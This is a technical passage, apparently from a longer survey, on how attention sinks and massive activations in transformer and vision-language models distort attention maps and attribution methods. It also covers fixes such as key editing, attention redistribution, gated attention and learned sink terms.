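Massive activations cause a similar saturation in the normalisation. Take a vector with one large coordinate $x$ and 4,095 others of size 0.2. After RMSNorm, the large coordinate becomes

$$u(x) = \frac{64\,x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 163.8}} .$$

The value of $u$ is 64.00 for $x = 2{,}000$, 63.99 for 1,000, 63.5 for 100 and 39.4 for 10. Halving the massive activation from 2,000 barely changes $u$, but setting it to zero changes $u$ by 64. Gradient times input at $x = 2{,}000$ predicts a change of 0.0026, about 24,000 times too small. So this method can give a token's hidden state a score near zero even when that token has the longest vector in the text and the model depends on it completely.

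Integrated gradients should correct this. They average the gradient over many points on a straight line from a baseline to the input, and with enough points the scores add up to the difference in output between the two. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language and vision-language models, reports that plain gradients can suffer from saturation and that integrated gradients gave the most reliable results of the gradient methods it compared.

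For a massive activation, however, nearly all of the change happens at the start of the line, with half of it occurring before $x$ reaches 7.4. The correct value of $u$ is 64. With 50 equal steps from 0 to 2,000, taking the gradient at the start of each step gives an estimate of 207, while taking it in the middle gives 34 and at the end gives 7. This calculation varies only one coordinate of a hidden state. Most users start from the token embeddings, where BOS has no massive activations yet, but they may have the same problem if massive activations appear abruptly along the path. Comparing the sum of the scores with the true change in output would reveal the error.

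Gradients can also be too large at a sink. Chen, Lin and Yao found that training gradients concentrate on the first token, so a ranking by gradient length can put that token first. In Gemma-3 models, the gradient calculation may fail. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation in which activations exceeded about 65,500, the largest number float16 can store, and the gradients became undefined. They used the more precise float32 format for these models.

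### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of the predicted token and distributes it backwards, so that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. If a number in the network is a sum of contributions $z_j$ and has relevance $R$, the usual rule gives contribution $j$

$$R_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_k z_k + \epsilon}\; R ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number with the same sign as the sum. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that transformers need additional rules for normalisation and for the product of attention weights and value vectors.

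If the product rule treats attention weights as constants, a no-op sink gets no relevance, while a broadcast sink gets a share in every text. Because total relevance is fixed, that share leaves less for the words. If a rule also passes relevance back through the softmax, the sink can receive relevance through its key even when its value is zero.

Sinks whose values oppose those of other tokens cause a further problem. Suppose the other tokens contribute 2.00 to one coordinate and the sink contributes −1.99. Without $\epsilon$, the other tokens receive 200 times the relevance of the sum, and the sink receives −199 times. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the $\epsilon$ rule because small denominators make the method unstable. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factors fall to about 18.2 and −18.1, but they add up to 0.09 instead of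 1, so the rule discards 91% of the relevance.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features inside a language model lead to one prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce a block's output from its input. The graph's nodes are active features, token embeddings, output tokens and the transcoders' errors. The researchers freeze all attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt so that the direct effects between nodes are linear.

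The effect of a feature at token $j$ on a feature at token $i$, through one head, is then

$$f_j \; a_{ij}\; \big(d_j\, W_V W_O \cdot e_i\big) ,$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of the first feature, $d_j$ is the direction it adds to the residual stream and $e_i$ is the direction to which the second feature responds. (The frozen normalisation scales are left out here.) A large sink share alone does not produce a strong edge. If the first token's value is near zero, its edges are weak however much attention it receives.

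But freezing the attention weights hides the sink's role as a switch. Suppose a word in the prompt lowers a head's sink share from 0.99 to 0.20. The total weight on the other tokens rises 80-fold, and the graph attributes the head's output to the tokens whose values it then passes on. The word that turned the head on may get no edge. Similarly, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because it acts mainly through attention patterns.

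Later tools and studies share this limitation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open-source version, *circuit-tracer*, and warned that such graphs often miss features relevant to attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out any influence on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses *circuit-tracer* and also treats attention as constant.

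In a joint replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders on GPT-2 and found that the high norm of the first token's vector distorted their evaluation. They put an end-of-sequence token before every prompt, which did not affect GPT-2's loss, and excluded that token from attribution. The extra token presumably took on the massive activations in place of the first real word.

They do not explain how the distortion arose, but large errors are one possible cause. If a transcoder reproduces an activation of 3,000 with an error of 1%, the error of 30 appears in the graph as its own node. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method could make the distortion worse, because it takes the absolute value of every edge before computing its share of a feature's input. If a feature receives +5 and −5 from the first token, and 3 and 1 from two words, the first token counts for 71% of the input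 even though its contributions cancel.

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by removing features from the underlying model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs are therefore useful for ordinary features, but this average does not measure how well they describe the first token.

### Explaining the attention weights as well

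*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. The score before the softmax is a product of the two tokens' vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, a bias and an error, the score splits into one term for every pair of parts. The key side of a BOS token is the same in every text, so these terms can show which features of the current token raise the sink's score and which lower it. But if the autoencoder's training excluded BOS, as in Gemma Scope, most of the key side may end up in the error term.

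The method explains each score but not how the scores compete for attention, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and a name has a score of 2. The sink then gets 95% of their combined attention. If the name's score rises to 8, the sink's share falls to 5%. The explanation of the sink's score is the same in both cases, so one has to examine the name's score as well to explain the drop.

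Their interventions also show why removing one head can understate its role. To change a prediction, they had to modify 3% to 10% of all heads, and they suggest that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to modify fewer than half as many.

A newer approach replaces the attention blocks too. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention has its own nodes in these graphs, and for each node Neuronpedia lists the pairs of features that contribute most to attention from one position to another.

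### What the model needs and what the input contributed

For a BOS token that is the same in every text, the methods give very different scores, and most of them are correct answers to different questions:

| Method | Score of the BOS token | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Set its massive activations to zero | Huge in some models, small in others | Does the model need these values? |
| Insert its vector from another text | Exactly zero | Does it carry anything specific to this text? |
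| Remove it from the softmax | Can be large even if its value is zero | Does the model need a place for surplus attention? |
| Gradient times value, or an attribution graph | Near zero for a no-op sink, possibly large for a broadcast sink | What does it pass on if attention stays fixed? |

Someone who wants to compress a model needs to know what the model depends on. But to find out which words led to an answer, it is better to leave the BOS token in place, replace one word at a time with a plausible alternative, and let the attention weights change. This also detects words that affect the answer only by turning heads on or off.

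The score still depends on the replacement. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should change the predicted capital from Austin to Sacramento, so "Dallas" gets a high score. Replacing it with "Houston" should leave the answer as Austin, so "Dallas" gets a score near zero even though the model used it.

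## Can the sink be removed so that the map can be read directly?

Three approaches largely remove the sink from view instead of correcting for it. Readers can delete it from the map, researchers can edit a trained model so that the sink attracts less attention, and developers can train models that do not need one. But the share of attention that goes to the sink also shows how far a head is switched off, and this information is easily lost when the sink is removed.

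### Dropping the first token and rescaling

A common shortcut is to delete the first token's column and rescale each row so that it sums to 1 again:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}, \qquad j \ge 2 .$$

In the three-token example, where the sink has a weight of 0.7, the rescaled map gives 67% to the second token and 33% to the third. The head's actual output is (0.16, 0.10), with length 0.19, while the rescaled weights would give (1, 0.33), with length 1.05. The rescaled map correctly shows how the head divides its attention among the tokens other than the sink, but it does not show that the head is nearly off.

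The rescaled map leaves out the sink's own vector and the factor $1-a_{i1}$, which scales what all the other tokens contribute. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* points out that this factor is an implicit gate, since one can write it as

$$1-a_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The gate opens when the combined score of the ordinary tokens exceeds the sink's score. In the example it stands at 0.3.

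A simple fix is to print this factor beside each rescaled row. This distinguishes two rows that both show 67% and 33% when one has a factor of 0.3 and the other 0.01. It is not enough for a broadcast sink, because deleting the column also hides a vector that the head added.

### Finding image sinks by their keys

In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, people use attention maps to see which part of an image a model attended to. Some programs also crop the most-attended region and feed it back to the model. Sinks among the image tokens make the maps unreliable for both uses.

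*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examined ten vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. Most of the tests use V\*, a benchmark with questions about a small object in a large image, where a box marks the object. An image token counts as a sink if it lies outside the box and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received 24% to 81% of the attention within the image in seven models and at most 12% in the other three.

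The sinks seem to depend little on the question, although a token outside the box could still be relevant to it. When the researchers replaced the question with a generic prompt, the old and new sets of sinks overlapped by 73% to 92%. The language model seems to affect the sinks more than the image encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but use different language models, and their sinks hold 2% and 24% of the in-image attention.

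Text in these models has a sink of its own, usually the first token. If an image token becomes a sink in the same way, its key should point in the same direction as the text sink's key. With $k_t$ for the text sink's key and $\bar k$ for the mean of all image keys, the researchers compute

$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar k\rVert}$$

in each head that has its own keys, and then average over these heads. They compared this measure with older ones by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other image token. Chance is 50%. In the worst of the seven models, the new measure still reached 99%. The length of the hidden state fell to 25% and the shortness of the value vector to 8%, both in a Gemma-4 model. In the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral, both older measures separated the sinks almost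 perfectly, so massive activations are a good guide to image sinks in some families only.

Two interventions at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B show that the direction of the key causes sinks to receive attention. Removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys reduced their share of attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. Giving eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key raised their share from zero to 97%. A random key of the same length raised it to 4%.

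### Editing the keys

The same study uses this direction to remove the sinks. If $\hat u$ is the unit vector along the text sink's key, every image token with a cosine above 0.5 gets the new key

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(k_j\cdot\hat u - m\big)\,\hat u ,$$

where $m$ is the median of $k\cdot\hat u$ over all image tokens. Suppose $\hat u$ is (1, 0), the median is 0.2 and a sink has the key (5, 1). Its new key is (0.2, 1). For a query of (1, 0), and without the usual scaling, the score falls from 5 to 0.2, so the sink's weight relative to any ordinary token falls by a factor of about 120. Queries and values stay as they were. If more than 2% of the image tokens pass the threshold, the edit skips that layer.

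The next table shows results for selected models on V\*. The first two columns give the share of images whose most-attended image token lies inside the box, averaged over several layers.

| Model | In the box before | In the box after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 73% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 73% | 73% | 98% |
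| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 71% | 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28% | 23% | 68% | 61% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% | 0% | 68% | 65% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 0% | 39% | 36% | 78% |

In the first four models, the edit changes the map a great deal but barely changes the answers. The object receives no more attention than before, but it moves up in the ranking because the sinks no longer outrank it. The attention they held goes to the text sink at the first token, whose share of the question's attention rises from 57% to 67% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The edit therefore cleans only the part of the map that covers the image.

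Choosing the right layer achieves part of the same improvement. At the best layer, around the middle of the network, the most-attended image token in Qwen3-VL-8B's unedited map is in the box for 80% of the images. The sinks dominate only in deeper layers. In Pixtral-12B, however, one image token at a fixed position dominates at nearly every layer, and the object never stands out in the unedited map.

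### Is the cleaned map more faithful?

A box marks where people find the answer, but the model may have used a different part of the image. The box results therefore show that the cleaned map matches human expectations better, but not that it more accurately shows which parts of the image the model used.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* also includes a more practical test. When a model becomes uncertain while reasoning, a program crops the most-attended window of the image and inserts it into the reasoning as a second image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and in 10% with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the crop raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one. Cleaning makes the map a better guide to useful parts of the image, although the raw map already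 provides most of the average gain in accuracy. A test of faithfulness would instead hide the most-attended patches and check whether the answer changes more than when other patches are hidden.

Reading the map may not require the edit. Within one head and one row, lowering a sink's score multiplies all other weights by the same factor, so they stay in the same order as if the sink's column were deleted. The study tried deleting every image token above 100 times the even share. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this put the most-attended remaining token in the box for 20% of the images, compared with 45% for the key edit over the same layers. The threshold misses weaker sinks, and in models with few sinks it removes tokens on the object. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above the threshold were inside the box, and deleting them lowered the success rate from 62% to 50%.

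Much of the key edit's advantage may therefore come from identifying sinks by their keys rather than by their attention. Researchers could check this without changing the model by deleting only the columns of the tokens that the cosine test flags. After averaging, the resulting map could still differ somewhat from the key edit's map, because the common factor varies between heads and rows and edits in early layers slightly change the vectors in later ones.

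### Where the key edit fails

In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, which cannot reach the text sink, image tokens seem to act as a substitute sink. When the researchers cut the number of image tokens from about 1,080 to 261, the whole prompt fitted into the window. The image's share of the question's attention in these layers then fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and much of the difference went to the text before the image. This is consistent with image tokens acting as a substitute sink, although using fewer tokens also makes the image coarser, which may have contributed to the drop.

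These substitutes have value vectors of ordinary size. Their contribution is 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the layer's whole attention output, so other tokens partly cancel it. Heavy attention on them therefore correctly indicates that they shape the output, even if they have nothing to do with the question. The edit hardly changes the map in Gemma-4-12B, where the largest share of attention on one image token falls only from 15% to 13%. Yet it disturbs this model's predictions more than 100 times as much as Qwen3-VL-8B's (a KL divergence of 0.531 against 0.004). For Gemma-4, the researchers leave the keys alone and read the few layers with full attention instead.

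The smallest models fail for a different reason. In layer 2 of Qwen3-VL-2B, the edit moves tokens that were only weakly aligned with the text sink, which creates a new sink that receives nearly 1,000 times the even share of attention. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers restores accuracy to 65%, close to the 66% of a repeated run without the edit.

### Redistributing the attention instead

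Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, treat the sink's attention as a surplus that the model should redirect to the image. They identify sinks by their massive activations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they check coordinates 1415 and 2533, where its base language model, LLaMA2-7B, also has massive activations. They count a token as a sink if the magnitude of either coordinate is at least 20 times the root mean square of the token's vector. Blocking the text's attention to the image sinks hardly affected performance, while blocking its attention to the same number of random image tokens reduced performance considerably.

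The method takes a fraction $\rho$ of the attention on all sink tokens $S$, including those in the text, and gives it to the ordinary image tokens $V$ in proportion to what they already have:

$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \rho \sum_{l \in S} a_{il}\;\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{l \in V} a_{il}}, \qquad j \in V .$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, and from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, another question-answering test. Gains were mostly smaller in newer models. These results come from redistributing attention only in heads that give at least 0.2 of their attention to the image and most of that to ordinary image tokens. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

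The sink's role as an off switch can explain that collapse. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, 0.1 to image sinks, 0.1 to ordinary image tokens and 0.1 to other text. Redistribution adds 0.48 to the ordinary image tokens, raising their share to 0.58, so a head that added almost nothing from the image now adds nearly six times as much.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports a version of the redistribution that moves only the attention on image sinks, tested on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention on the object rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and two to three in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy did not change, even with all heads included, perhaps because the first token kept its attention. The answers changed more often than they did after the key edit. The two studies used different models and moved different amounts of attention, so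 they do not directly contradict each other.

Redistribution is unsuitable for reading a map, even where it improves answers, because the new map comes from a model that computes something different from the original. The key edit has this problem only to the extent that it changes the output. The cropping program avoids it by running the edit in a separate pass that only produces the map.

### Gated attention

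Developers who train a model from scratch can give each head another way to switch off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares several gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The most effective one multiplies the head's weighted sum of values by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

$$o_i = \Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)\,W_O, \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) .$$

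The gate $g_i$ can have one number for each coordinate of the value vector or a single number for the whole head.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Mean gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 0.172 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 | 5.801 |
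| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every token | 36.4% | 0.335 | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative about why sinks exist. A gate that cannot go below 0.5 cannot switch a head off, and the sink hardly shrinks. The sink almost disappears only if each head has its own gate that can approach zero at some tokens and stay open at others. This is what the sum-to-one account predicts. (The paper's text says that a shared gate and a gate on the values do not reduce attention to the first token, but its own figures show a fall of more than a third for both.)

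Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gates of this kind. The first column of their maps should be much fainter, which makes the other cells easier to see. But the maps don't show the gate values, which averaged only 0.116 in the best model of the comparison. In the three-token example, a gated head without a sink could give the second and third tokens 67% and 33% of its attention and have a gate value of 0.18. Its output would be as small as that of the original head with its sink. Its map would be the same as the one the shortcut produces, so a reader would need the gate value to know that the head is nearly off.

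One advantage of the ungated model is that, if its sink has a value vector near zero, the attention map shows how far the head is switched off. In a gated model, a reader has to extract the gate separately, and software that displays only $a_{ij}$ will not show it.

The omission matters most when people average over heads. Suppose that in the earlier pronoun example, the head that attends to the name has a gate of 0.9, the 11 idle heads have gates of 0.1, and no head has a sink. The idle heads then give all their attention to the previous token, and a plain average gives that token 92% and the name 7%. Weighting each head by its gate gives the previous token 55% and the name 40%. This is better, but the previous token still comes out ahead because the idle heads' gates add up to 1.1, more than the 0.9 of the head that attends to the name.

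A gate with a single number per head does not change how tokens rank within a row, but a gate with one number per coordinate can. For example, if two tokens have values (1, 0) and (1, 1) and weights of 67% and 33%, the gate is (0.05, 0.9), and the output matrix leaves both coordinates unchanged, then the tokens contribute (0.033, 0) and (0.017, 0.30). The token with the larger weight supplies only about 10% of the summed lengths. For models with per-coordinate gates, value-weighted attention and contribution weights must therefore be computed with the gate applied to each value vector before the output matrix.

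A fainter first column does not show that the rest of the map has become more faithful. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* evaluates gates by their effect on predictions, benchmark scores, training stability and performance on long texts. None of these measures whether the tokens with the most attention matter most to the prediction. One could test this by training two models that differ only in the gate, removing each model's most-attended ordinary tokens from the input, and comparing the effect on its predictions with the effect of removing random tokens. The gate also does not make all attention more even, since in the last layer it strengthened the existing tendency to attend to individual tokens. As described earlier, Fesser and colleagues found that gated vision transformers have more broadcast sinks than ungated ones.

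### Learned sink terms

OpenAI's gpt-oss models keep the softmax but add a term to its denominator. With $b$ for a number that each head learns, the attention weights become

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{l\le i} \exp(s_{il})} .$$

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the learned sink lets a head attend to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds trainable gates to gpt-oss, explains that the model discards the share assigned to the sink and does not rescale the remaining weights, so each row sums to less than 1. Su and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as another model that uses a learned sink.

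This design should be the easiest to read. The missing part of each row goes to something whose value is exactly zero, so it can't be a broadcast sink. The sum of the row shows how far the head is on. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and the learned sink has 0.7. If both tokens' scores rise by 2, their weights become 0.51 and 0.25, and the head's output grows by a factor of about 2.5. In ordinary softmax attention, raising all scores equally changes nothing. A program that rescales each row to sum to 1 would show 67% and 33% in both cases, bringing back the problem of the shortcut.

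The learned term does not always replace the first token as the sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks at the first token in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers. These sinks alternate from layer to layer, probably because every second layer can attend only 128 tokens back and so often cannot reach the first token. Measuring the term's effect in gpt-oss would require a copy of the model trained without it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes such a comparison for a different model. The learned term absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not improve consistently either, so the developers left the term out of their final model.

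Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the first token remains useful because the learned term has no value vector, so a head that needs to add a constant vector must still get it from BOS. But when Gu and colleagues gave small models an added key whose value was fixed at zero, the sinks at the first token disappeared completely. The score of that key depends on the query, whereas the learned term in gpt-oss, $b$, is the same for every token. A head in gpt-oss can therefore shift attention to its learned sink only by lowering the scores of all ordinary tokens, while it can shift attention to the first token by changing its query. This difference could explain the remaining sinks even if heads don't need a constant vector. Testing a larger model in which the term has a learned key but no value would help to decide between the two explanations.

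A reader of gpt-oss attention maps therefore has to look at both the missing part of each row and the weight on the first token, and only the missing part is certain to contribute nothing to the head's output.

### Registers and a first token with content

Registers are extra learned tokens that stand for no word or part of an image. The attention weights and the output take their usual form, with the registers $R$ as additional tokens:

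$$o_i = \sum_{r \in R} a_{ir}\,p_r + \sum_{j \notin R} a_{ij}\,p_j .$$

A register gives the sink a separate token but does not reduce it. When registers take over attention from image patches, as in DINOv2-G, the map of the image becomes cleaner, since fewer patches stand out only because they are sinks. But deleting the registers from the map and rescaling the remaining weights still hides how inactive a head is, and it removes a real contribution if a register acts as a broadcast sink.

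In language models that always saw BOS first during training, BOS already works much like a register. A register would move the sink away from an ordinary word only in models that normally read text without BOS, such as GPT-2. But in Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, adding a learned extra token did not prevent massive activations.

*BOS Summary* takes the opposite approach and makes the sink carry information about the prompt. At one layer, while the model processes the prompt, BOS can attend to all later tokens, so its output becomes a weighted average of their values. Every other token keeps the normal causal mask. In Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. But attention to BOS becomes harder to interpret. BOS now holds a mixture of the whole prompt, so its column can no longer be safely ignored as a constant, and a later token's weight on BOS does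 not show which words that token drew on.
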